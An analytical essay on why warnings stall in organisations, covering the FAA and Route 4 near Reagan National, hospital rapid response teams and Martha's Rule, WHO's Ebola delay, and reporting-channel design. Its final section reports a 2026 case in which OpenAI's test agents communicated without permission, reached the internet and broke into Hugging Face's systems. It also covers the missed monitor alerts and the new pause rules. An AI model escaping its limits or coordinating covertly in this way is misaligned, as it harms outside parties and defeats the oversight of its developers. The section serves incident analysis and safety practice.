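Reviewing encounters one at a time also hides the total risk. Suppose one in 1,000 encounters within 500 feet ends in a collision. Someone reviewing a single near miss would be right to think the danger was small, but at 5.6 encounters a month, there would be a collision about every 15 years. After the accident, investigators mapped the encounters from the radar data and found a cluster at the collision site and others to the north and south of the airport. An analyst in 2024 could have seen that all the clusters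 needed attention, even without knowing which one would produce an accident.

Controllers in the airport tower had recognised the danger themselves. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or removing that stretch of Route 4. The group made further proposals in later years, and members recalled getting no explanation of why the FAA had not adopted them. When the group asked for the danger spots to be marked on pilots' charts, the FAA refused, saying that "hotspots" referred to movements on the ground.

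The controllers could propose a new route, but only regional FAA directors could make one. The directors also had to review every helicopter chart once a year, but the FAA could not produce records of any such review for Washington. An annual review would have put the route in front of somebody with the power to move it. Without one, nobody had to answer the controllers' proposals by a fixed date.

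At least 11 years passed between the near collision of 2013 and the fatal one. The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the fatal collision. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to keep helicopters off that stretch of Route 4 when planes were using the runway. The FAA removed the stretch from its charts three days later, 44 days after the collision killed 67 people. It evidently could have made this change before the collision.

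Fear of the consequences played a part too. In 2023 the regional radar centre that directs planes to the airport asked for fewer arrivals per hour because controllers were struggling to space them out. The centre's manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political".

To address the scattered records, NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of all such encounters, and promptly tell the people involved. Some evidence supports prompt notice, since one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off warnings in airliners. Radar also detects encounters that nobody reports. Airline pilots filed about 18 reports a year in the scheme that investigators searched, while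 radar tracks imply about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet. Even if every report described one of these encounters, the scheme would have captured only about a quarter of them.

The main objection to a public database is that the FAA already had enough evidence about Route 4. The investigators concluded that its air traffic organisation had been made aware of the risk and had several opportunities to recognise it. Airlines and journalists could use the database to ask awkward questions, but nobody would have to answer them. People might also start to ignore it. Researchers estimate that 81–87% of the conflict alerts in control towers are nuisance alerts, and one could be heard during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. The database would do more if a named official had to review the route by a set date and publish the decision once there had been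 a set number of encounters at one place.

The NTSB's recommendations now face the same problem as the controllers' proposals. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports that Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, told senators in February 2026 that the FAA still had no simple definition of a close call. By September the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026). By then the FAA had reviewed helicopter routes in four cities, was reviewing them in six, and had issued a directive to keep planes and helicopters apart. In November a National Academies review, *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, found that some of the hazards around the airport remained.

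### Patients who get worse on the ward

A smaller delay on the night of the collision occurred because people too far from the event decided whether to test the controllers. Federal rules called for alcohol tests within two hours and drug tests within four, whenever possible. The FAA left the decision to a telephone conference of managers, which could begin up to three hours after the first notification, so staff could follow the procedure and still miss the alcohol deadline. Homendy reports that the decision took almost three and a half hours, by which time the controllers had left. They took drug tests 18 to 20 hours after the accident and never took alcohol tests. The NTSB wants an on-site supervisor to decide without waiting for approval.

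Hospitals have tried a similar remedy for patients who deteriorate on ordinary wards. A nurse notices that a patient is breathing faster and his blood pressure is falling. She tells a junior doctor, who may try a treatment and wait before ringing a senior colleague, who may then ring intensive care. Each may be unsure whether to call the specialists or leave that to the next person, while the patient gets worse.

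A rapid response team is meant to remove that doubt. Its members have intensive care skills and come to the ward when called. Any member of staff may call them once a patient meets a listed criterion, typically one such as a pulse above 140 or below 40, a systolic blood pressure below 90 or a sudden loss of alertness. Under most lists, staff may also call if they are seriously worried, even when every measurement is normal. English hospitals use a points system, the National Early Warning Score, in which a total of five should prompt an urgent review and seven an emergency one.

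The MERIT trial, which Hillman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce medical emergency teams or to carry on as before. Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the teams and 5.9 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

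The teams may have done little good, or staff may not have called them often enough. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. If a team halved the harm among the 30% of patients it saw, total harm would fall by 15%, and a trial of this size could easily miss an effect that small.

Late calls are also common. Chen and colleagues (2015) further analysed the trial's hospitals and found that about three in ten emergency calls came more than 15 minutes after the patient first met a criterion. Patients with late calls were more likely to die, even after adjustment for other recorded differences.

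The link between late calls and deaths may come partly from how ill the patients were, which is called confounding by severity. Suppose 40% of very ill patients and 10% of less ill patients die, however quickly the team comes. If 60 of 100 patients with late calls are very ill, 28 of the 100 die. If only 20 of 100 patients with prompt calls are very ill, 16 die. Late calls would then be associated with more deaths without causing any. Adjusting for severity helps only if the records show how ill each patient was. Confounding can also make late calls look less harmful than they are, because staff may call fastest for patients who collapse dramatically, many of whom die whatever anyone does.

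The MERIT figures also suggest that a formal right to call is not enough. A nurse who bypasses a doctor to call the team risks annoying someone she works with every day, and may look foolish if the patient turns out to be fine. These risks would lead some staff to wait even when the criteria clearly authorise them to call.

Martha's Rule in England gives patients and their families, who don't have to work with the doctor afterwards, the right to ask for an urgent review. It is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis at 13 in 2021. An inquest found that a change in her care could have prevented her death. The BBC's *Mother behind Martha's Rule shares scheme's early success* reports that patients who are getting worse, or relatives who feel that staff are ignoring their concerns, can ring a number at the hospital and ask its critical-care outreach team for a review. The scheme began at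 143 pilot sites in spring 2024, and the National Health Service extended it to all acute hospitals in England in September 2025.

NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) reports 12,301 calls in that period. Of these, 4,047 helped identify a patient who was deteriorating. There were about two false alarms for each real deterioration, a far better ratio than for most of the filters described earlier. The calls led to changes in treatment for 2,310 patients. Staff moved 524 of these patients, about one for every 23 calls, to a higher level of care, in what the service calls potentially life-saving interventions.

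NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) reports that families and carers made 72% of the 13,481 calls received by the end of that month. Hospital staff also use the scheme. The Independent's *The ‘life-saving’ impact Martha’s Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026) reports more than 1,500 calls from staff, over 1,000 of which identified a patient who was rapidly getting worse. That is about two-thirds of staff calls, compared with a little over a quarter of the others. That staff made so many calls suggests that their hospitals' ordinary channels were failing them as well.

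The main objection is that these figures can't show how many lives the scheme has saved. There is no comparison group, and some of the 524 patients would have reached intensive care anyway a few hours later. A few hours can matter in sepsis, but the published counts don't record how much time the calls saved. A second worry is the load on outreach teams, whose other patients wait while they answer calls. So far the load looks manageable, since the two NHS totals imply about 1,200 calls in March 2026, or five or six for each participating site. Calls could rise, because only about one person in three knows of the scheme. The National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding a fuller evaluation of outcomes, staffing and costs.

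### WHO and the Ebola emergency of 2014

Sometimes it is clear who must decide, but that person hesitates because acting has serious drawbacks. Under the International Health Regulations, only the director-general of WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern, after consulting a committee of outside experts. In 2014 this declaration was the only formal alarm in the regulations, so the director-general could not issue a lower-level alert under them.

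Ebola took hold in Guinea in spring 2014 and spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. In April WHO called the outbreak "unprecedented" at a press conference, but DW reports that no international mobilisation followed. The director-general declared an emergency on 8 August, almost five months after the outbreak had taken hold, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015). Almost 1,000 people had died by then, and more than 11,000 had died by May 2015.

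If cases doubled every four weeks, they grew eightfold in the 12 weeks from mid-May to 8 August. The delayed declaration may explain some of that growth, but not all of it, because a declaration does not itself treat patients. It can bring money, staff and political attention, and the aid agency Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argued that an earlier one would have brought a faster response.

WHO knew about the Ebola outbreak throughout. According to Harvard Gazette's *An indictment of Ebola response* (2015), Ashish Jha, who led Harvard's Global Health Institute, said that people at WHO were aware by the spring that it was getting out of control. WHO's outside reviewers, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, could not at first explain why warnings from about May to July had not led to an adequate response, and said they were still examining political, cultural, organisational and financial factors.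 Their final report, Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), called the delays in declaring an emergency significant and unjustifiable.

Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that WHO officials discussed an emergency declaration in June 2014 and worried that it could anger the countries with Ebola, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. These fears were reasonable. After the declaration, a number of countries restricted travel beyond what WHO had recommended, and the panel found that this caused political, economic and social harm to the countries with Ebola. WHO also depends on the governments it risked offending, and it had been heavily criticised for overreacting to the 2009 influenza pandemic. The harm from a declaration was certain and would come at once, while the people whom a delay would harm had not yet fallen ill and could not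 complain.

Politics is only part of the explanation. WHO also lacked the capacity to run a large emergency response, and the panel thought in 2015 that it still lacked that capacity. An earlier declaration might therefore have brought much more publicity without adding many treatment beds.

The panel's remedy was an intermediate alert, which would let WHO issue a warning before an outbreak met the conditions for a full emergency. MSF supported the idea. In its reply of July 2015, WHO passed the proposal to a committee that was to review the regulations. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Ebola/EVD* (2015) reproduces the reply.

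Amendments to the regulations took effect ten years later, on 19 September 2025, but they added a level at the top instead. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency". MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) lists conditions that include a virus threatening to cross borders and health systems that may not cope. The new level may help WHO get governments to act once a disease is spreading widely. It would not have helped in June 2014, when the difficulty was declaring the ordinary emergency. The director-general still makes that decision with the same kind of committee, and nothing in the new rules penalises a government that responds with a travel ban.

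The amendments also don't bind every state. The regulations cover 196 states, but governments could reject the changes before 19 July 2025 (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). The United States did so, as did a few others that mostly cited national sovereignty, according to the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries that thinks the rejection misguided.

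An intermediate alert could delay the declaration of a full emergency, as the threshold rule from the earlier discussion of false alarms shows. Suppose declaring a full emergency causes 40 units of harm if the outbreak turns out to be minor, and ignoring a serious outbreak causes 60. If these are the only two options, the director-general should declare once she thinks the probability of a serious outbreak is above 40%. Now add an intermediate alert that causes only 5 units of harm if it proves unnecessary but prevents only half the harm of a serious outbreak. She should then issue the alert once the probability is above about 14%, but declare a full emergency only when it is above about 54%.

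| Probability that the outbreak is serious | Full emergency is the only alarm | Intermediate alert also available |
|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | No alarm | No alarm |
| 14–40% | No alarm | Intermediate alert |
| 40–54% | Full emergency | Intermediate alert |
| Above 54% | Full emergency | Full emergency |

The intermediate alert lowers the threshold for the first alarm from 40% to 14%, but raises the threshold for the full emergency from 40% to 54%. In these invented numbers the later emergency is worth accepting, because every choice in the table is the one with the lowest expected loss. That result depends on the intermediate alert preventing half the harm. If governments treated it as a reason to wait for the full emergency, WHO could easily look active without prompting any action in the weeks when action matters most. Governments might also respond with the travel bans that made the full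 emergency so damaging, and the alert would then lose its main advantage of doing little damage itself.

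## Whether one central channel is faster than several

Many of the failures described so far seem to call for a stronger centre, an office that receives every warning directly and has the power to act on it. The argument for building one has four premises:

- People who learn of a problem early, or their superiors, often have reasons to hide it.
- A direct line to the centre takes those people out of the path.
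- The centre can see patterns that no single place can.
- The centre can act on what it sees.

If all four conditions hold, one direct line should bring a faster response than warnings that pass through local offices, but this conclusion doesn't follow if any of them fails.

Local officials sometimes hide bad news, as Wuhan's did, but American hospital staff apparently failed to report harm mostly because they did not think there was anything to report. Where nobody is hiding anything, the local office can start acting and send the centre a copy of its report, so there is no reason to bypass the local office.

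A direct reporting channel bypasses intermediaries only if they can't keep a report from being entered. According to *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (Liu, 2021), China's channel covered 98% of medical institutions at county level and above by the end of 2011, and more than five unexplained pneumonia cases in one area should have automatically brought investigators from the national disease agency. But the trigger counted only cases that hospitals had entered, and in December 2019 Wuhan's hospitals had entered none. Such a channel can be worse than none, because officials in the capital may take an empty database to mean that a city has no outbreak. Lv and colleagues suggest connecting the system to hospitals' diagnostic records, so that it would detect cases without anyone deciding to report them. They warn that the problem might return in another form as long as local leaders can issue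 binding orders.

The centre's wider view helps when a problem is visible only by comparing several places, such as five villages that share a water supply. A nurse who sees a patient's blood pressure falling doesn't need to compare it with cases at other hospitals. If the centre sees no more than the local office does, it offers only a way to bypass people who want to hide something, which a newspaper or a neighbouring office could also provide.

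In the cases described so far, the premise that fails most plainly is that the centre can act. Liu retells a doctor's recollection that, at a meeting in Wuhan on 10 January 2020, experts from Beijing wanted the city to report its 41 confirmed cases and more than 100 suspected ones. The next day the city announced only the 41. So the centre's own people had the facts but could not publish them. The 2007 emergency law had put the city in charge. Lv and colleagues explain that legislators hoped this would speed up the response, because SARS had shown that health officials alone managed complex emergencies badly. A warning that bypassed the city government therefore still had to return to it before anyone could act.

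Chinese experts disagree about the remedy. Liu reports that Zhong Nanshan, who confirmed that the disease spread between people, wants the disease agency to have some administrative power, while its director, Gao Fu, thought it more important to free its technical work from interference. The January meeting is evidence for Zhong's view, because the experts had already given sound advice but lacked the power to publish the figures themselves. Lv and colleagues conclude that officials' incentives and the relations between levels of government matter more than centralisation itself. They seem right about the reluctance to report, but even if city leaders had had better incentives, the agency would still have been unable to warn anyone.

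### Layers and parallel channels

The structure of an organisation affects how its members' honest mistakes add up. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two structures. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every layer approves it. In a polyarchy, as they call it, any unit can approve a project alone, and a project that one unit rejects can still go to another. They had firms and bureaucracies in mind, but a warning that needs approval to move on is in the same position as a project.

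If each of two units approves a project with probability *p*, the hierarchy approves it with probability *p*² and the polyarchy with probability 2*p* − *p*². The polyarchy therefore lets through more good projects and also more bad ones. The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the chance that the two units disagree, so the choice between the arrangements comes down to what should happen to disputed cases. For warnings, parallel channels are better when

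*t* × *M* × *a*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *t*) × *A* × *b*(1 − *b*)

Suppose one warning in 100 is true, and each reader passes on 90% of true warnings and 10% of false ones. If two readers disagree about a warning, their judgements cancel out and the probability that it is true is still 1%. Sending it on is then worthwhile only if missing a true warning is more than 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

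Sah and Stiglitz also let the units choose how strict to be. Units in a polyarchy become stricter, because nobody rechecks what they approve and another unit has already rejected some of the projects they see. In the case Sah and Stiglitz solved in full, the polyarchy did better whenever fewer than half of the projects were good. This seems to favour parallel channels, since most warnings are false, but the case assumes that a bad project loses exactly as much as a good one gains.

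An organisation can also keep its layers and change the rule for approval. Sah and Stiglitz show that a chain in which a project goes ahead unless every layer vetoes it makes the same decisions as a polyarchy, where any one unit can approve a project on its own. A ministry could apply that rule to warnings, although each layer would then have to tell the next which warnings it had rejected.

The difference grows with the number of layers. Suppose a true warning has to pass through four layers, each of which passes it on with probability 0.9. It arrives with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. With a second, identical chain that fails independently of the first, the warning is lost only when both chains lose it, so it arrives 88% of the time. A direct line has at best one layer, which at the same reliability would do slightly better, at 90%. The second chain also saves time, because the first report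 to arrive is enough. If each chain independently takes two days half the time and ten days the other half, one chain averages six days and the faster of two averages four.

These gains depend on the chains being independent, which they often aren't. The same nurse may have to start both reports, or the same hospital director may have to sign them. The table shows what happens when the two chains share some of their four layers.

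| Layers that the two chains share | Chance that a true warning arrives |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| One | 83% |
| Two | 78% |
| Three | 72% |
| All four | 66% |

An order from above can do more damage than a layer shared by several reporting chains, because it can make every layer less reliable at once. One instruction to Wuhan's hospitals would have stopped reports through any number of chains that ran through their managers.

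A second chain also lets through more false alarms. Suppose each layer passes on half of the false warnings it receives, so that one chain lets through about 6% of them and two let through 12%. Among 1,000 warnings, ten of them true, the second chain delivers about two more true warnings and 58 more false ones. It is worth adding only if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. The extra reports also delay the others. In the queue described earlier, a second chain in these proportions would raise the office's load from 25 reports a day to 47, and the time for each report from one hour to eight.

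Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as processors of limited capacity, and judges an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to go from receiving information to carrying out a decision. Adding layers can shorten this delay at first. If each report or summary takes an hour to read, one person needs 16 hours to read 16 reports. Four people who read four each, and a fifth who then reads their four summaries, take eight. But 15 people arranged in four layers, each reading two items, still take eight hours. Van Zandt (2001) points out that combining information about a changing situation takes time even when many people share the work.

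In *The Firm as a Communication Network* (Bolton and Dewatripont, 1994), people read faster when they specialise in one type of information, and the most efficient networks are centralised, with managers delegating to subordinates only when they are overloaded. This suggests adding a layer only once the central office can't keep up with its reports. Every item also tends to take about the same number of steps to the top, which suits routine information better than an emergency. The model assumes that everybody wants the organisation to decide well, so it leaves out concealment. It supports a central office as an efficient way to process reports, but doesn't address whether people will send them.

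### The alert of December 2019

Some bypass channels lie outside the organisation. The best known in public health is ProMED, a public service that the International Society for Infectious Diseases has run since 1994. Volunteers collect outbreak reports, and expert moderators comment on them before they go out to subscribers.

The leak that alerted Beijing to the outbreak also reached ProMED. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), internet users posted the Wuhan health commission's two urgent notices within minutes after the commission issued them on 30 December 2019. Ai Fen, a senior doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, sent colleagues a photograph of a patient's laboratory report with a positive SARS result circled in red. Li Wenliang passed it to former classmates a few hours later. The photograph alerted journalists to what the notices might mean.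 A Chinese reporter called the commission's hotline and confirmed that the notices were genuine, and the story appeared the next morning.

A ProMED moderator, Marjorie Pollack, had meanwhile heard about Wuhan from a colleague in Taiwan. In a profile on the service's website (ProMED, 2023), she recalls searching for an hour and a half for a second, independent source, and regarding the disease as "SARS-like until proven otherwise". An automatic alert system in the United States flagged the outbreak at about the same time but rated its seriousness only three out of five. ProMED published *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019), a machine translation with a request for more information, less than three hours after the Chinese story.

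The International Health Regulations allow WHO to take account of unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to verify them. The government must answer within 24 hours. WHO's headquarters saw the ProMED post on 31 December, and its office in China formally requested verification on 1 January. China says it began regularly informing WHO on 3 January.

Compared with that date, the unofficial route saved about three days. But WHO might have learned of the outbreak on the same day without ProMED. A July 2020 AFP report carried by Dawn describes a revised WHO chronology in which WHO's China office itself found a statement on the Wuhan commission's website on 31 December. The commission might not have published that statement so soon if its notices hadn't leaked the night before, so the leak may have contributed more to the time saved than the mailing list did.

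Most of the apparently separate sources depended on what health officials in Wuhan and its province had written down. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 31, 2019* (2019) mentions two other websites, FluTrackers and Avian Flu Diary, that were following official and media reports, and Hong Kong's health authorities cited the provincial health commission. Ai's photograph was the main exception. ProMED's moderator contrasted the local government's transparency with the SARS outbreak, which was a fair reading of the documents she had but turned out to be badly wrong.

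The most important information, whether the disease spread between people, came through a much smaller channel. Liu reports that before travelling to Wuhan, Zhong, who did not trust local officials, asked doctors there whether staff in the main hospitals had fallen ill. This bypassed the officials who had misled the previous expert group.

### How much faster unofficial reports are

In *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012) studied 266 outbreaks that WHO had listed between 1996 and 2009. Unofficial sources were the first to make 39% of them public, a median of 23 days after the outbreak began. When a government was first, the median was 33 days. Chance could explain the gap, which nearly disappeared after adjustment for region and period. The two medians also describe different outbreaks, so they don't show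 how long a government would have taken to announce one that an unofficial source had reported first.

*Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity of formal and informal source outbreak reporting* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015) compares the first official and first unofficial reports of the same 111 outbreaks in the second half of 2012. The unofficial report came first in 70% of cases, and the median official delay was 1.26 days. Earlier studies had found gaps of 16, ten and four days, so governments seem to be catching up. Part of the narrowing probably comes from the method, because two of those studies timed WHO's own announcements, while the 2015 study counted reports on any government website or social media account.

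Some of the remaining delay yields better information. In 61% of the pairs the first two reports contained the same facts, but when the official report contained more, such as laboratory results, the median delay was almost seven days. Governments were no slower to report severe diseases than mild ones, which counts against the idea that they withhold embarrassing news. However, the study started from outbreaks that governments had announced, so it could not include any that a government successfully hid. The unofficial feeds missed 35% of the announced outbreaks. An agency that relied on either channel alone would have lost a good deal of speed or coverage.

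*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes five months in 2023 in which South Korea's disease agency used WHO's tool for scanning news and websites. It took eight trained staff to reduce 99,945 items to 2,844 signals and 425 events, or one event for every 235 items. They spotted eight of the events an average of 20 days before WHO posted them. That figure overstates the gain, because WHO may know of an event well before posting it. The agency first learned of seven other events through WHO's restricted site for national officials, which is good evidence that a centre learns of events its members miss.

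Many alerts never lead to an explanation. *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022* (Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues, 2025) reports 310 such outbreaks in people and animals, found with an AI-based system called EPIWATCH. The system found reports of one, a cluster of pneumonia in an Argentine hospital, by 22 August 2022, a week before the authorities notified WHO. The cause proved to be *Legionella*. The researchers followed each outbreak for three months but could find a cause for only 14% of them, with 40% explained in rich countries and 11% in poorer ones. People or animals really were ill in the unexplained outbreaks, so these weren't false alarms, but an outbreak without a known cause gives an agency little idea of what to do.

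The first alert also gives a government only part of what it needs to know. In *Beyond early warning*, McKnight, Aboushady and Lane (2024) measured the time from the first alert to the formal report of a later, crucial finding in seven international outbreaks from the 2010s. It took 205 days to report that Zika was linked to birth defects, and 1,706 days to report that MERS, a coronavirus first identified in 2012, can persist in some patients. The researchers also note that not every country responded strongly to the first COVID-19 warnings. Saving a day or two on the first report can't make up for weeks in which nobody knows what the report means or acts on it.

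### Combining a centre with other routes

A mixed design sends every report to the centre as soon as somebody files it, so that analysts can compare reports from different places. It also lets local staff take small, reversible steps at once, and gives anybody whose warning stalls a protected second route that avoids the people who stalled it.

If the regional officer in the village example had been allowed to close the well for three days, he could have acted two days before the ministry did, and the ministry could have reopened the well if he was wrong. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, a two-day delay means about 60% more cases.

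Lv and colleagues recommend a similar division. They would centralise data, containment standards and the sharing of medical resources across the country, and have local authorities carry out the measures. Local offices need the power to protect people quickly, but the mixed design fails if they can also hold back reports, as happened in Wuhan.

People who use the second route need protection if they turn out to be wrong. Liu describes a 2020 Beijing regulation that lets anyone report a public health emergency and excuses false reports made without malice. Martha's Rule in English hospitals goes further in one respect, because a call must lead to a clinical review.

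The design has drawbacks, beginning with duplicated effort. More than 110 member states use WHO's scanning tool, according to its *Public health round-up*, so many offices must be reading the same articles. Some of this duplication is useful because offices judge events differently. The Koreans, for example, decided that five events on WHO's list did not concern them. But repeated reports can be mistaken for confirmation when they all come from one document, as in December 2019. Whoever combines the reports has to trace each one to its origin, as Pollack tried to do, and that takes time.

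Unclear responsibility could do more harm, because it can cancel the whole gain from a second channel. People may leave a report to a colleague, as some American hospital staff apparently did. If a second chain makes everybody a little less careful, so that each layer passes on 80% of true warnings instead of 90%, each chain delivers only 41% of them. Together they deliver 65%, slightly fewer than the single careful chain did. The remedy is to make one named person responsible for each warning, whichever way it arrived, and to mark warnings that another channel has already rejected. Sah and Stiglitz point out that such labels let the second reader apply a different standard, though somebody has to pay for the labelling.

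The hardest objection to answer is the risk of leaks and panic. A public alarm is difficult to take back, and if agencies had broadcast all 310 unexplained outbreaks, the public would never have learned what most of them were. WHO addresses this by posting events on a restricted site for national officials and publishing outbreak news for everyone. But confidential warnings are easier to ignore, and publicity did the most to prompt action in December 2019. Officials also cite the risk of panic when they simply want silence. Ai's hospital reprimanded her, and its Communist Party secretary accused her of harming Wuhan's stability.

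A time limit could help with both problems. The office that receives a confidential warning would have a fixed period to act or explain why it won't, after which the sender could publish without penalty. Security researchers commonly give software companies a deadline, often 90 days, before they reveal a flaw. For a disease whose cases double every few days, the limit would have to be a day or two, which leaves little time to check the warning, so some false alarms would become public. Offices could also learn to send a standard reply just before the deadline.

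## How AI developers escalate incidents inside the company

A warning can also stall inside a single company. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that work through tasks on their own, often for hours) that OpenAI was testing communicated without permission, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's staff and monitors had detected signs of trouble three times before the break-in. OpenAI was running the tests itself, so it could have stopped them without asking anyone outside the company.

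### From the first sighting to the shutdown

OpenAI described the sequence in a technical report published on 26 August 2026. The table lists the main alerts and decisions, with the number of days from each to 20 July, when the company blocked the test completely.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What OpenAI did | Days until the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to | Agents' work continued | 55 |
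| 27 June | A security monitor raised an alert, which staff traced to a test of hacking ability | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had taken control of an internal server | Took the server offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and resumed tests on 7 July | 15 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether OpenAI's own data was affected | 4 |
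| 19 July | A monitor raised another alert at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the test at 17:37 | 1 |
| 20 July | Its evidence matched Hugging Face's | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test and went public the next day | 0 |

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The June alert therefore came 14 days before it, and the outage six days before it.

The time from detection to action depends on which action counts. The first step that limited harm was taking the server offline on 5 July, 40 days after the first sighting. But the agents were back on the internet by 8 July, so the 55 days to the full block are a better measure of the delay. Closing the market in Wuhan was a misleading end point for the same reason.

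The choice of starting point matters even more, because a response looks quicker when it is timed from the alert that finally led to action. In the introduction to its report, OpenAI dates its detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. From that point, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test, and the company told Hugging Face within a day and the public within two days.

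Stopping all work with the model family behind most of the break-in took longer than blocking one test. By 23 July staff had reported that this work had ended, but they later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

Hugging Face also held part of the evidence, and on 20 July it told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been in touch on 17 July, but OpenAI was asking as a customer worried about its data, and neither company connected OpenAI to the attack. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week after the event.

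### Why the warnings did not rise

OpenAI's main explanation is that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the agents had been communicating, and did not see what it meant. But the team in May had seen some of this communication, and the on-call staff had traced the June alert to it, so at least two groups below the leaders had important information that the leaders lacked. OpenAI does not say whether either group tried to pass it on.

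It also does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. They probably took the alert as a sign that the test was working, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The air traffic reviewers near Reagan National Airport made a similar mistake when they judged each close encounter by whether a pilot had broken a rule.

In July the responders treated the problem as a security fault. They closed the hole, reported it to the server software's maker and restarted the tests. These steps made sense against a human intruder, who would probably have had to start again. But the next agents had the same training and the same kind of task, and so the same reasons to look for another way out. OpenAI acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The response needed both security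 staff and alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems act as their developers intend.

Nobody seems to have considered the three warnings together. Suppose the warnings are independent, each is four times as likely when there is a serious problem as when there isn't, and the chance of a serious problem was 2% before the first warning. One warning raises that chance to about 7.5%, two to 25% and three to 57%. Each group might then reasonably have thought a serious problem unlikely, while somebody who knew of all three warnings would have thought it more likely than not. The warnings were probably not fully independent, because similar agents had used the same server, so the combined probability would be lower.

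The example also suggests acting on weaker evidence. If a breach at another company is 200 times as bad as pausing a test for a day, the threshold rule described earlier justifies a pause when the probability of a breach is about 0.5%, so even the first warning was enough.

OpenAI also had not switched on its chain-of-thought monitors for the tests that led to the break-in. These monitors check the reasoning that many AI models write out as they work, known as a chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. Before the break-in, according to a summary in AI News, one of them flagged problems with the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes and found every incident that staff had reported, as well as some they had not.

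OpenAI now accepts some blame for its handling of the warnings. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* more bluntly described several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

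### The new rules

OpenAI has changed how quickly alerts must reach staff and what staff must then do. Its monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment themselves, and they are expected to pause it if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

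Under the new rule, a test with a severe alert stops unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue, whereas in June the test continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop. The new rule comes close to the low threshold in the calculation above. If the alert of 19 July had paged staff at once under this rule, a pause would have been due by 12:33, about five hours before responders began stopping the test.

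The other changes are these:

- a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, graded by severity, such as attempts to get past a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents
- clearer decision rights for pausing work, isolating systems, notifying affected outsiders and approving a restart
- a single process for misbehaving models within the company's existing incident plan, with named teams that must take part
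- tools to halt a given kind of test across the whole company
- chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and tests that let models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools

In August, OpenAI was still developing the severity list and the tools for halting tests. It eventually wanted systems that would shut down dangerous work without waiting for a person.

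The pause rule has the first three of the four parts of a complete decision rule described earlier. It lacks the fourth, which is who decides if the responsible person can't be reached. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test if the people paged do not respond.

The rule for restarting is much less complete. OpenAI promised to clarify who may approve a restart, but its published account does not say who that is or what evidence they need. The decision to restart on 7 July made the break-in possible, and a pause that ended once the immediate fault was fixed would not have prevented it. After July, OpenAI was more careful and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested the new safeguards.

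Strict rules for pausing could also produce alarm fatigue, and tired staff may be too quick to decide that an alert is false. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged a similar problem in its reviews of training tasks in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI's rule also depends on how strictly tired staff interpret the word "conclusively".

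### Whether a page would have prevented the break-in

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because disallowed communication between the agents resumed on 8 July, about two and a half days before the first confirmed breach early on 11 July, so a good monitor would have had time to detect it.

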